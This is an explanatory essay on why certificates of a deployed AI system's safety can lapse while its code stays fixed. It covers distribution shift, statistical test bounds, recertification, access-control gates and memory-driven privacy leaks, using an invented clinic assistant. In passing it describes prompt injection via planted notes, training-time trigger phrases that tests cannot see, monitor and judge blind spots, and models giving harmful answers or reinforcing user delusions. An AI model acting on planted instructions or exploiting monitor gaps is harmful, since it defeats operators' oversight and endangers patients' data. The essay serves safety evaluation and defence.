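# How a deployed AI system can stop meeting its safety requirements while its code stays the same

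## What stays fixed, what changes, and what a certificate claims

A deployed artificial intelligence (AI) system has a fixed part, made up of the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), the system prompt (standing instructions from the operator) and the application code. This part can stay identical for months, but its surroundings rarely do. They include the people who use the system, what they ask, the documents it searches, the outside programs it calls and the records it keeps of earlier work. Someone usually tests a system before it goes into use. A certificate is any formal finding, by a regulator, an auditor or the developer, that the system met stated requirements at the time of that test. Many of the requirements concern alignment-relevant properties, which are behaviours such as refusing harmful requests, keeping data confidential, staying within granted authority or treating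 groups fairly. A system can come to break such requirements more often than it did under test, even though nobody has changed its fixed part.

In an invented example, a clinic runs an office assistant built on a language model on its own server. The assistant answers questions from the front desk, searches a shared folder of clinic documents, looks up appointments and patient records, and saves notes on earlier conversations. It must not reveal a patient's information to anyone without a right to it, and it must not give dosing advice or change a prescription. In January testers run 3,000 test cases, drawn from the previous autumn's requests, and find no violations. In June an engineer compares the weights, prompt and code with the January copies and finds that they match byte for byte.

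One request shows why the match proves less than it seems to. A receptionist types that Maria Ortiz's daughter is on the phone, asking when her mother's next appointment is. The code searches the shared folder and finds the clinic's rule on relatives who call. It queries the record system for Mrs Ortiz's appointments and listed contacts, and fetches any saved note that mentions her. Then it joins the system prompt, the question and everything it retrieved into one long text, from which the model generates an answer.

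In January, the rule allowed the assistant to share appointment details only with listed contacts. Mrs Ortiz's record listed only her son, and there were no notes, so the assistant declined to give the date of her appointment. In March, a receptionist added the note "daughter handles Mrs Ortiz's appointments", meaning only that the daughter drives her mother to the clinic. In June, the record still listed only the son, but the assistant gave the date. It also gave the reason for the visit, because the record system now returned the reason along with the time.

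The response is *r* = *F*(*x*, *d*, *t*, *m*), where *F* is the fixed part, *x* the input, *d* the retrieved documents, *t* the tool results and *m* the memory. (Most models also generate words partly at random, so *r* can vary even when all of these stay the same.) The January test examined *F* at 3,000 combinations of *x*, *d*, *t* and *m*. An identical *F* guarantees the same behaviour only when the combination is also the same.

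*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) maps 262 papers on validating agents, which are systems that work through a task in several steps with tools and memory. It notes that classical component tests run a program against stable stand-ins for the outside world and treat correctness as something to establish before deployment, whereas an agent's failures often arise from the way its planner, memory, tools and users interact. It classes 105 of the papers as mainly about behavioural evaluation and only 14 as mainly about validity over time. These counts don't measure the quality of the research, but they suggest that little of it has looked at whether test results remain valid later.

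### Five sources of change and two kinds of shift

The surroundings can change in five places.

| Source | What it covers | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | What people ask | The clinic takes on the residents of a nursing home, and many more relatives phone |
| Users | Who is asking, and with what authority | In April the clinic opens the assistant, until then a tool for receptionists, to patients on its website |
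| Retrieval corpus | The documents that the system searches and adds to the model's input | Someone saves a spreadsheet of unpaid bills, with names, in the shared folder |
| Tools | Outside programs or services that the model can call, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections | The record system starts to return the reason for a visit with every appointment |
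| Memory | Records of earlier interactions that the system stores and reads again | The March note about Mrs Ortiz's daughter |

Any of these can also make the assistant safer. If a manager removes old patient lists from the folder, the assistant has less patient data to leak.

The violation rate is the share of interactions in which the system breaks a stated requirement. If *p*ₖ is the share of requests that are of kind *k*, and *q*ₖ is the share of those in which the system breaks a requirement, then the violation rate is the sum of *p*ₖ*q*ₖ over all kinds. The effect of a change on this rate depends on whether it alters *p*ₖ or *q*ₖ.

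An input shift is a change in how often each kind of input occurs, while the right response to each stays the same. Suppose the assistant never fails on routine bookings but leaks something in 1% of requests about a relative. In the test distribution, the mix of situations from which the testers drew their cases, requests about relatives made up 1%, or about 30 cases out of 3,000. The overall violation rate was then one in 10,000, so a test of that size would most likely find no violations (statistical bounds determine how high a rate such a result can rule out). Once the nursing-home families make up 20% of requests, the overall rate rises twentyfold to one in 500, although no kind of request has become riskier.

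A conditional shift is a change in the right response, or in the outcome, for inputs that look the same as before. Suppose a clinic requires that results go only to the clinicians treating the patient. In January, a receptionist asks the assistant to send Mr Novak's results to Dr Patel, who is treating him, and the assistant correctly sends them. In May, Mr Novak moves to another doctor. If the receptionist then makes the same request and the assistant sends the results to Dr Patel again, it breaches the requirement, even though neither the requirement nor the text that reaches the model has changed.

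Whether a change is an input shift or a conditional shift depends on what information the system receives. If the code looked up the treating doctor before every such request, Mr Novak's move would appear in the tool result. That would be an input shift, because the clinic would be handling more requests in which the named doctor and the record disagree. A count of incoming requests can reveal an input shift. To detect a conditional shift, someone has to check whether the answers are still right, because the requests look the same as before.

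### Vendor updates, new laws and new measuring instruments

Three other situations produce the same complaint, that the system passed in January and fails in June, for different reasons.

In the first case, the part assumed to be fixed had changed. If the clinic had rented its model over the internet, it would have identified the model by name, and vendors update models without changing their names. The standard example is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. Of 100 sensitive questions that a model should not answer directly, GPT-4 answered 21% in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5 went from 2% to 8%. GPT-4's accuracy in telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.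 GPT-4's accuracy fell partly because the June version did not follow the instruction to reason step by step; its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four.

Between GPT-3.5's March and June versions, 27% of its answers to a survey of opinion questions changed. Chance does not explain a difference of this size, because asking the same version twice changed only 2.8% of answers in March and 7.0% in June.

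These results involve replacing one model with another, so they aren't evidence that an unchanged model can go bad. March and June were separate snapshots, and OpenAI offered both at the time of the study. A customer with a version pin, a setting that holds a component at one named version, could have stayed on the March model. A name that the vendor can point at newer versions gives no such protection, though the resulting change can be an improvement. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested the model name gpt-5-chat-latest in October 2025 in 14 conversations with a simulated user drawn to delusions or conspiracy theories. Helpful behaviour, such as pushing back, outweighed harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing the delusion, by roughly ten to one. In August, under the same name, harmful behaviour had outweighed helpful behaviour by about ten to one. The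 August figures come from an earlier benchmark run, so some of the gap could be due to differences in set-up. But the corresponding name for GPT-4o, compared in the same way, gave about the same results in both months.

A change in the legal standard is simpler. If a new privacy rule in May requires written consent before a clinic tells even a listed contact about an appointment, an answer that complied in January breaks the law in June. This resembles a conditional shift because the right response has changed, but the cause is a new requirement, whereas in Mr Novak's case the facts changed under the same requirement. The clinic can learn of the new rule by reading the law, without measuring anything.

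Testers often use a second AI model to judge the answers, and that judge can change too. By June the clinic may have a newer one that flags replies the old one passed. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) argues that a judge need not be perfect for a before-and-after comparison. Its biases cancel as long as they are the same both times, except where the change falls wholly within its blind spots. If the clinic switches judges between tests, the biases no longer cancel.

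Test settings can also change the results. Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and operators shorten or disable that step to save money. Kaplan trained a small open model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, its answers looked like those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share grew. An unchanged model could therefore get different results in a January test with reasoning on and a June test with it off.

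The choice of questions can make a change look bigger or smaller. In the first version of their study, Chen and colleagues reported that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying primes had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. In the revised test, half the numbers were composite, and accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June model called almost every number composite, which scores close to zero on primes and close to half on an even mix. In their programming test, the scoring rule determines whether the result falls or rises. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10% because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. With the marks removed, the share that passed rose from 52% to 70%.

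### Where the certificate draws the boundary

The idea that a program can fail without changing is much older than language models. In a 1980 article, the software researcher Meir Lehman distinguished what he called E-type programs, which mechanise a human or social activity. The summary *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (2020) quotes him as saying that such a program "has become a part of the world it models". *Lehman's SPE-classfication* (2017) draws from the same article the point that using the program changes what people do and expect, while the world also changes for other reasons. Lehman's law of continuing change, as worded in Lehman and Ramil's *Rules and Tools for Software Evolution Planning and Management* (2001), holds that an E-type system needs continual adaptation or else "becomes progressively less satisfactory in use". Critics objected that the early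 laws rested on a single, untypical IBM operating system. That objection is fair for the laws about growth rates and workloads, but the narrower observation that a program's fitness depends on something outside it does not rest on those data.

In machine learning, concept drift occurs when the relation between inputs and correct answers no longer matches the one in the training examples, as when a spam filter is used on a new kind of fraud. Conditional shift is the same idea applied to stated requirements.

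One could object that an assistant with five months of notes and a fuller folder is a different system from the one that passed in January, so nothing decayed while it stayed fixed. *Software Evolution* (Lehman and Ramil, 2003) partly agrees: "In a strict sense software does not decay." Instead, it says, assumptions built into the software become invalid when the world outside changes. It defines a program as satisfactory for as long as it is compatible with the solution required and with the domain in which it runs. By that definition, a program can stop being satisfactory when the required solution or the domain changes, even if the program does not.

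Whether the June assistant counts as the same system depends on where the clinic drew the system's boundary in the certificate. The clinic could have drawn it in at least two places.

Suppose the certificate covers the weights, the prompt and the code. Then the June assistant is still the certified system, even though its violation rate has gone up. The certificate stays formally in force as long as the files match, but a patient can learn little from it about how the assistant behaves with June's folder and notes. A certificate for the model alone would cover even less. Kirgis and colleagues compared GPT-4o on the ChatGPT website with what OpenAI's documentation presented as the same model, reached through the programming interface. The website version referred users to outside help 40 times as often, so a finding about one version would have been a poor guide to the other.

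If the certificate also covers the contents of the folder, the versions of the tools and an empty memory, the objection is correct. The June assistant is then a different system from the one certified, so no certified system has got worse. But the certificate lapsed the first time the assistant saved a note, probably within an hour of opening on the first day, and the clinic has been running an uncertified system ever since. (European law has its own test, called substantial modification, for when a changed system needs fresh approval.) The clinic could keep a certificate valid for longer by certifying a range of surroundings, such as any folder without patient names in it, and by naming revalidation triggers, which are events or measurements that require part of the original testing to be repeated. Lehman and Ramil similarly recommended recording the assumptions behind ordinary software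 and reviewing them whenever its domain of use changes.

Neither boundary includes the callers. A saved note could be considered part of the assistant, but the nursing-home families hardly could, and they alone caused the twentyfold rise in the input-shift example. So the objection applies at most to changes in memory, documents and tools.

The certificate claims that on a day in January, with that day's folder, tools and empty memory, the assistant broke none of its requirements on 3,000 cases drawn from the previous autumn's requests, as judged by the graders then at work. That claim is still true in June. In *The AI Evaluability Gap*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) treat confidence as a property of the evidence, not of the system. A decision such as "keep this running" is warranted only if the current evidence supports confidence above a threshold, which should be higher where people could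 come to harm. They imagine two hospitals with the same diagnostic model and the same measured accuracy of 94%. Only one can defend its decision to use the model, because it introduced the model by a randomised rollout, logs every clinician override and watches for drift, while the other has only the accuracy figure.

Their framework is conceptual and offers no way to calculate the confidence, but it does show the gap in the clinic's reasoning. The January finding supports the claim that the assistant meets its requirements today only if today's surroundings are still close enough to those of the test. The January results contain no evidence of that, so the clinic has to get it from monitoring, which means measuring the system repeatedly in use and having a rule for what to do when the result changes.

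## What a one-time test can establish in theory

The clinic's testers found no violations in 3,000 cases. Basic probability is enough to calculate which violation rates this result can rule out, and how that guarantee changes when the system's surroundings change.

### What 3,000 clean cases rule out

Suppose the testers draw each case independently from the test distribution, and let *v* be the violation rate on that distribution. The chance that all *n* cases are clean is (1 − *v*)ⁿ. A run of 3,000 clean cases would be almost impossible if *v* were 1%, but would have a 74% chance if *v* were 0.01%. By convention, statisticians rule out every rate at which a clean test would have less than a 5% chance, so the borderline rate solves (1 − *v*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *v*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *v*, ln(1 − *v*) is close to −*v*, so *v* ≈ 3/*n*,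 which is known as the rule of three. With 3,000 clean cases, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is 0.1%.

The 95% confidence level means that an assistant whose true violation rate is above 3/*n* has less than a 5% chance of passing a test of *n* cases without a violation. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this particular assistant's rate is below 0.1%, because that chance also depends on how plausible a higher rate was before the test.

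Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the rule to published safety tests. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer once in a thousand prompts has a 59.4% chance of passing all 520, and it takes about 2,995 prompts to push its chance of a perfect score below 5%. For a model that fails once in a hundred prompts, 299 are enough. A model that fails once in 100,000 prompts has a 36.8% chance of passing even a test of 100,000. Kaur argues that such tests are informative about common failures but reveal very little about rare ones. Calculating the bound also requires the number of prompts and the number of failures. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that a reported failure rate of 0%, with no denominator or rounding convention, does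 not even establish that there were no failures.

Independence is harder to get than it looks, because people who write test cases tend to write variations on a theme. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of variants per theme and *ρ* is the correlation between their outcomes. Suppose the clinic's testers wrote 120 requests and made 25 variants of each, with a correlation of 0.1. Their 3,000 cases would then carry about as much information as 880 independent ones, and the bound would rise from 0.1% to roughly 0.34%. (The correction is an approximation, but clustering always pushes the bound in this direction.)

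Passing a test once is also only limited evidence that a model will keep answering that request safely, because models generate their answers partly at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models without trying to get round their refusals. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. The 3/*n* rule still holds, because it bounds an average over both requests and answers. But testers cannot rule out a harmful answer to a request that passed in January, because the model generates a new answer each morning when a receptionist types it.

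For a task with several steps, what a test establishes also depends on whether the agent can keep its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task made up of ordered milestones. In its worked example, the task has four milestones, the agent has failed all ten attempts at each, and the developer wants to claim with 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, these results support the claim for up to 169 single-step attempts. If the agent keeps each milestone it has reached, they support it for only 10. If, after the test, the agent is given a place to save its progress, most of what the test established could therefore be lost, even if no step has become easier.

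### The same assistant with a different mix of requests

Suppose the clinic's assistant has the violation rates below, which the testers cannot see. Third parties are people who ask about someone else, such as relatives, carers and insurers.

| Kind of request | Violation rate | Share in the January test | Share in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.02% | 99% | 80% |
| From third parties | 3% | 1% | 20% |
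| **Overall violation rate** | | **0.05%** | **0.62%** |

In January the overall rate is 0.99 × 0.02% + 0.01 × 3%, or about 0.05%. At that rate, 3,000 cases produce no failures about 22% of the time, so the testers were only a little lucky. Their bound of 0.1% was correct. By June no component of the system has changed, but third parties make up 20% of requests. The rate is now 0.80 × 0.02% + 0.20 × 3%, or about 0.62%, which is six times the certified bound.

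The January record held little evidence about third parties, because only about 30 of the 3,000 cases came from them. At a true failure rate of 3%, there is a 40% chance that 30 cases all pass. Taken alone, 30 clean cases put the upper bound on the failure rate for third parties at about 10%. If the testers had drawn 300 cases from this group, they would almost certainly have found the problem, since the chance of all 300 passing at a 3% failure rate is about one in 9,000. Drawing more cases is easy, but it only works for kinds of request that somebody thought to list before the test.

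If the clinic knows how the mix of requests has changed, it can calculate an upper limit on the June violation rate without running new tests. There are two standard ways to do this, and the first is the ratio bound. For each kind of request *k*, *p*ₖ is the old share, *p*′ₖ is the new share and *q*ₖ is the violation rate. The new overall rate is the sum of *p*′ₖ*q*ₖ, which equals the sum of (*p*′ₖ/*p*ₖ) × *p*ₖ*q*ₖ. It therefore cannot exceed the old overall rate multiplied by the largest ratio of new share to old. For the clinic, the largest ratio is 20% to 1%, or 20, so the June rate is at most 20 × 0.1% = 2%.

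The other method adds to the old violation rate instead of multiplying it. The total variation distance between two mixes is the share of traffic that has moved from some kinds of request to others, here 0.19. In the worst case, every request in that share causes a violation, so the new rate is at most 0.1% + 19% = 19.1%. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) derives a bound of this form for a reasoning system that declines to answer when it is unsure.

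Both bounds are valid, and the true rate of 0.62% lies below both. Which bound is tighter depends on the change. If third parties had grown from 0.01% of requests to 1%, the ratio would have been 100 and the ratio bound 10%, while the distance bound would have been about 1.1%. For the clinic's actual change, neither bound is very reassuring. To keep the ratio bound at 0.1% after the twentyfold rise, the testers would have needed 60,000 clean cases from the January mix, whereas 3,000 from the June mix would have been enough for a 0.1% bound.

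The calculation also assumes a single violation rate for all "requests from third parties", but measurements of rewording suggest that real requests are much less uniform. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, then estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each version. For many requests, the probability changed by several orders of magnitude. Qwen2.5-7B had an estimated probability of 0.0002 of giving a harmful answer when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, and 0.45 when asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread". These large changes come from the worst of 25 paraphrases, so the typical change was smaller, but no attacker had to search for those wordings.

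Ordinary sampling would be far too slow to measure probabilities like these. Angell and colleagues altered each model's internal activations to make a version that gives harmful answers more readily. They sampled from this version and weighted each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. This method applies the identity behind the ratio bound to answers instead of requests, and it requires that the altered model be able to give every answer the original could. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

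The clinic's count of requests by topic can therefore stay level while the violation rate changes. If the nursing-home families phrase their questions differently from earlier callers, the 3% may become 1% or 10%, and the ratio bound won't reflect the change unless each phrasing is counted as a separate kind of request. Forecasts have the same problem. Angell and colleagues used estimates from 30% of their paraphrases to accurately predict the worst-case risk on the other 70%, but they had split the set at random, so both parts came from the same distribution. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes a harder test, in which a forecast fitted on some families of prompts was used to predict the worst failure probability on others. For a small model without special training, the forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases. Training the model to fail more predictably reduced the error,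 but that training used samples of the prompts expected in deployment.

### Situations the test never contained

In April the clinic opened its assistant to patients on its website. No January case resembled a request from a patient at home, so the old share of such requests is zero and the ratio of new share to old share is infinite. The distance bound stays finite, but it counts every one of these requests as a violation. If they make up 30% of traffic, the bound allows a violation rate of 30.1%, and almost all of that figure comes from this assumption rather than from the test.

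Conditional shift is a worse problem for both bounds, because they stay low even when violations increase. When Mr Novak changes doctors, the mix of requests stays the same, so the ratio is 1, the distance is 0, and both bounds are still 0.1%. But every request to send his results to Dr Patel now leads to a violation. The two formulas allow the shares *p*ₖ to change but treat the rates *q*ₖ as fixed, and here one of the rates has changed.

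Kaur states the general result that a clean test on one distribution puts no limit on the violation rate under another unless some further assumption links the two. All the violations could lie in a region that the test almost never sampled but that users reach constantly. To see how far apart the distributions are in practice, Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. Prompts within the benchmarks had a textual similarity of about 0.18 with one another and about 0.06 with the real queries. This gap shows only that the benchmarks don't resemble ordinary traffic. They may well resemble attacks, as their designers intended.

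Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove that two models can get identical test results and still behave differently in use. They construct two models that differ only in the weight they give to one input feature, which is always zero in the test data. Every measure that a tester can compute from test inputs, correct labels and outputs is therefore the same for both. Once the feature appears in use, only one model goes wrong. The proof establishes that such pairs exist but not that they are common, though a trigger phrase that an attacker plants during training has this form. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that certification should include evidence from inside the model, such as which features its decisions depend on. The theorem covers only what testers can learn before deployment, so it does not apply to a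 monitor that sees new inputs as they arrive.

A guarantee can fail completely under a shift in the data while the system still seems fairly accurate. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) reports on language models that classify network traffic. A calibration step was supposed to ensure that each model's set of proposed labels contained the right one 90% of the time. On traffic from a different dataset, the sets contained the right label in none of 2,000 samples for any of the 12 combinations of model and data. Two of the models still ranked the right label first 77 to 78% of the time in one pairing of datasets. The mathematics behind the guarantee includes no check that its assumption holds, although anyone watching the size of the sets would have noticed a shift this severe.

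### Repairing a certificate after a shift

An operator who notices a shift can try to correct the old evidence instead of starting again. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works for a gate, a component that passes on a model's answer only when a reliability score is high enough. Precision is the share of passed answers that are correct, and coverage is the share of requests for which the gate passes an answer. A gate can nearly always raise its precision by accepting lower coverage.

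The models in this experiment sorted short requests to a virtual assistant by what the user wanted. Priye and colleagues certified the gates for a precision of at least 0.90 and then changed the traffic in a controlled way, using five trained models with 30 repetitions each. To create an input shift, they raised the share of requests that fitted none of the assistant's categories, which was 6.25% in the original pool. When the share reached 30%, the unchanged gate's precision fell to 0.753. To create a conditional shift, they left the requests alone and turned a fraction of the models' confident correct answers into errors.

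| Change | Repair | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input shift, to 30% out-of-scope requests | Reweighting with the true shares | 0.935 | 0.455 |
| Input shift, to 30% out-of-scope requests | Reweighting with estimated shares | 0.867 | 0.687 |
| Conditional shift, 5% severity | Recalibration on new labels | 0.913 | 0.517 |
| Conditional shift, 10% severity | Recalibration on new labels | No certificate | 0 |

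Reweighting resamples the old calibration data until its mix of requests matches the new traffic. Using the true shares in the new traffic, reweighting brought the gate's precision back above its target of 0.90, but the gate then held back more than half of all requests. In practice an operator has to estimate those shares. Priye and colleagues estimated them with a classifier trained to tell old traffic from new, and the gate's precision fell short of the target.

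Reweighting cannot correct a conditional shift because the mix of requests stays the same, so someone has to label new answers as right or wrong. At 5% severity, fresh labels restored the precision but cut coverage roughly in half. At 10%, the procedure could not certify any gate, so the system answered no requests. Monitoring was too slow to protect the people already using the system. A monitor that checked two signals at 40 points, with labels for 5% of the traffic, detected a 2.5% conditional shift within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

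The number of labelled examples needed to certify a system again depends mainly on how close its error rate is to the limit. If the certificate allows an error rate of 10% and the true rate is 5%, Priye and colleagues calculate that one group of requests needs 179 labelled examples for an 80% chance of passing. If the operator wants separate guarantees for fifty groups, each needs 450. If the true error rate is 9%, each of the fifty needs 13,407. A system that has slipped from 5% to 9% therefore still meets its requirement, but showing this takes about 30 times as many labels. Demanding targets can also make a certificate nearly useless, even without a shift. In a separate trial with a model that chose which tool to call, the gate passed every call at a target of 0.70 but only 17% at a target of 0.90.

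Reweighting is least useful where the system itself changes the traffic, because the ratio of new to old frequencies is then unknown. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) makes this argument about electricity grids, where a controller's decisions determine which operating conditions come up next. Its method draws a new sample under current conditions instead of modelling the shift. An office assistant also changes its traffic, though to a lesser degree, because people who find that it answers questions about relatives will ask more of them.

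More elaborate guarantees have the same problem. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) gives guarantees for judges that label a model's answers as safe or unsafe. PAC-Bayes theory bounds a judge's error on new cases by its error on a labelled sample plus a penalty. The penalty grows with the length of the shortest available description of what the judge learned, and shrinks as the sample grows. Lamb and colleagues severely compressed what the judges had learned, in one set-up to 80 bits. On a dataset of about 300,000 labelled answers, they could then guarantee an error rate of at most 16.9% to 22.6%, depending on the model. They could guarantee nothing for judges fine-tuned in the standard way, because the bound was 100%.

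The certificate holds only while four things stay the same: the weights of the model being judged, its text-generation settings, its system prompt, and the distribution of prompts. That distribution may include attacks, but if it changes, someone has to recompute the certificate on a new labelled sample. The clinic could confirm the first three conditions by comparing files. The fourth covers retrieved documents, tool results and saved notes as well as callers' questions, so that condition would have failed within days of the clinic opening.

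A judge with an error rate in this range couldn't confirm the clinic's figures. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of acceptable answers and the true violation rate is 0.05%, false alarms will outnumber real violations by about twenty to one.

### Limits enforced outside the model

All these guarantees are fragile because the model decides what to do based on what it reads. Some requirements need not depend on the model. If an agent works through a bank account without permission to send payments, the bank will refuse a payment whatever the model writes. A requirement that the agent send no payments then has a violation rate of zero for every kind of request, including kinds no tester imagined, and a change in the mix of requests does not affect that rate. The clinic can likewise give its assistant an account on the record system that can read prescriptions but not change them.

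A system prompt instruction that forbids changes to prescriptions is no substitute for a hard mechanism that prevents them. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls such instructions "Pretty Please" enforcement. It argues that they are useful for guiding a model but carry no guarantee, so an operator should prefer a hard mechanism wherever the rule is precise enough to allow one.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) works out which rules are precise enough to enforce. Its main example is an assistant that sends email and transfers money, with a gate that checks each action before it takes effect. The gate can exactly enforce a daily cap on payments to any recipient by keeping a running total and refusing any transfer that would exceed the cap. It can also stop the assistant from sending anything after the user withdraws access. In general, a gate can enforce a rule exactly if every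 breach occurs at an identifiable action and the gate can determine, from the record so far and other facts available to it, that the next action would be the breach. The rule "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" fails this test because there is no breach yet when the payment goes out, and nobody can take the money back afterwards.

A gate can only partly enforce a ban on emailing personal information to unapproved recipients with a fixed rule. It can check the list of recipients, but deciding whether a message contains personal information requires interpreting its meaning, which only a fallible judge can do. Ray shows that an operator can still calibrate such a judge to a chosen rate of missed violations, provided that the violations in use resemble those in the calibration data. That condition can fail if the violations change after deployment. Calibration may also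 produce a gate that blocks everything. And once a gate starts blocking actions, the agent may try others, so an operator can't rely on logs from an agent without the gate to predict how well the gate will work.

By this standard, the clinic's requirements fall into different classes. A read-only account enforces the rule against changing prescriptions. No permission setting can enforce the rule against dosing advice, because that rule concerns what a sentence means. Permissions can only partly enforce confidentiality. The record system can withhold a patient's data, but once the data is in the model's input, the model determines what is repeated.

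Even a hard limit rests on assumptions that changes in the surroundings can break. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves guarantees against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, and lists seven conditions for them. Among these, the model must reach its tools and any untrusted source only through the monitor, a new session must clear everything the model kept from untrusted text, and outsiders must be unable to write to sources the system trusts, which rules out trusting a calendar that accepts invitations from strangers. The conditions fail if the agent uses a browser that the monitor does not control, or if retrieval carries memory from one session to the next, as it does with the clinic's saved notes. The read-only account would still stop the assistant from changing a prescription, but a planted note could steer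 it towards using a permitted action harmfully.

The limit must also be correct. *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a system that lets an agent's action through only if it satisfies a written policy, and states that the mechanism cannot compensate for a policy that permits too much or trusts the wrong source. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) places a similar checkpoint between an agent and its tools, and notes that the guarantee depends on reliably identifying the agent making the call. At the clinic, the permission to read appointments came to expose the reasons for visits as well, although nobody had changed the permission. Similarly, if an outdated list names Dr Patel as Mr Novak's doctor, enforcing it perfectly will send his results to the wrong person.

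The implementation may also be faulty. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of systems that let users control what agents may do, found twelve that enforce their rules deterministically, some by asking the user to decide. Many of the reviewed systems specify their rules formally, but none comes with a proof that its enforcement is correct.

Still, these assumptions are much easier to monitor than a violation rate. They concern permissions, routes to tools, lists of trusted sources and the data each tool returns, and an engineer can compare most of them directly with January's settings. But the clinic has to read the assistant's answers to find out whether it has started to give dosing advice.

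## Experiments on agents that accumulate memory

The clinic's assistant was tested in January with an empty memory and has been saving notes since. To learn whether the notes raise the violation rate, an experimenter has to let the memory grow while keeping everything else the same. Watching an agent over time doesn't isolate their effect. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave an email agent 1,867 messages from one mailbox at the energy company Enron, in date order from January 2000 to August 2001. The running total of violations rose both for a version that remembered earlier messages and for one that answered each message without that memory.

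A running total of violations can't fall, so some rise was certain. The emails also changed as Enron headed for collapse. Their volume surged and their topics grew more sensitive, which can make any agent look worse over time, with or without memory. The agents with memory committed more violations than the one without, but that difference alone doesn't show whether the risk grew as the memory filled up.

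### The same probes at every stage

Al-Tawaha and colleagues solved this by separating the messages that fill the memory from the messages that test it.

1. They reset the agent and replay the first 200 messages of a stream, then the first 400, and so on, so that the agent builds up its memory as it would in use.
2. At each stage they freeze the memory and give the agent the same 40 test requests, or probes. The agent can read its memory but not add to it, so the probes leave no trace.
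3. They give each probe to the same model, with the same settings and no memory.
4. They blame memory for a violation only if an AI judge finds the answer with memory unsafe and the answer without it safe, and if the unsafe content matches something in the retrieved notes.

The last condition guards against chance differences between the two answers.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran streams of messages through eight memory designs. The streams were Enron mailboxes and two invented sets of about 4,000 messages each, one for a medical practice with 13 overlapping patient storylines and one for a university registrar's office. None of the invented messages was an attack.

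| Design | What it keeps | What it retrieves |
|---|---|---|
| Full memory | Every message | Everything, in order |
| Short-term memory | A fixed number of recent messages | The most recent messages |
| Long-term memory | Every message | The messages most similar to the request |
| Generative Agents | Every message, plus reflections that the model writes | A mix of recent, important and similar items |
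| MemoryBank | Summaries of blocks of time, in place of the messages | Similar summaries |
| Self-Controlled Memory | Every message and a summary of each | Similar items, often as summaries |
| MemGPT | Several tiers, with older material repeatedly summarised | Similar items, often as summaries |
| MemTree | A tree whose branches summarise the items below them | Similar branches and items, whatever their age |

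On the invented streams, the share of probes with a memory-induced violation reached about 0.3 to 0.5 (12 to 20 of 40 probes) for designs that search widely through old material, such as long-term memory, Generative Agents, Self-Controlled Memory and MemTree. For short-term memory, the share stayed flat, often at 0.1 to 0.2 (4 to 8 probes). The Enron rates were lower, at roughly 0.05 to 0.15, but the designs ranked in the same order.

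These figures don't measure how often such violations happen in practice. To make the test hard, Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose harmless requests on which at least one design had already failed in a pilot run. On a random set of requests, the violation rate also rose with memory but was lower throughout.

The judge inflated the rates too. A human annotator checked 855 pairs of answers and found that the judge had caught every memory-induced violation, but that only half of the violations it reported were real (62% for the medical practice and 29% for the registrar). If the checked answers are typical, a measured rate of 0.4 means a true rate of about 0.25 at the medical practice and 0.12 at the registrar's office. Kaplan pointed out that constant errors would cancel out of the trend, and Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these errors don't depend on memory length. That is plausible for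 most of them, but in 26 of 159 disagreements the judge wrongly flagged a person's own data as a leak about someone else, and a fuller memory holds more of that data. Checking the judge separately at each memory length would show whether its errors increase as memory grows.

The method also doesn't count violations that memory prevents, so its rate can't show a net benefit. The human check could show one, because it covered answers with and without memory. The annotator judged 83 of the 855 answers without memory unsafe (9.7%), against 177 of those with memory (20.7%), so memory caused a net increase in unsafe answers on these requests.

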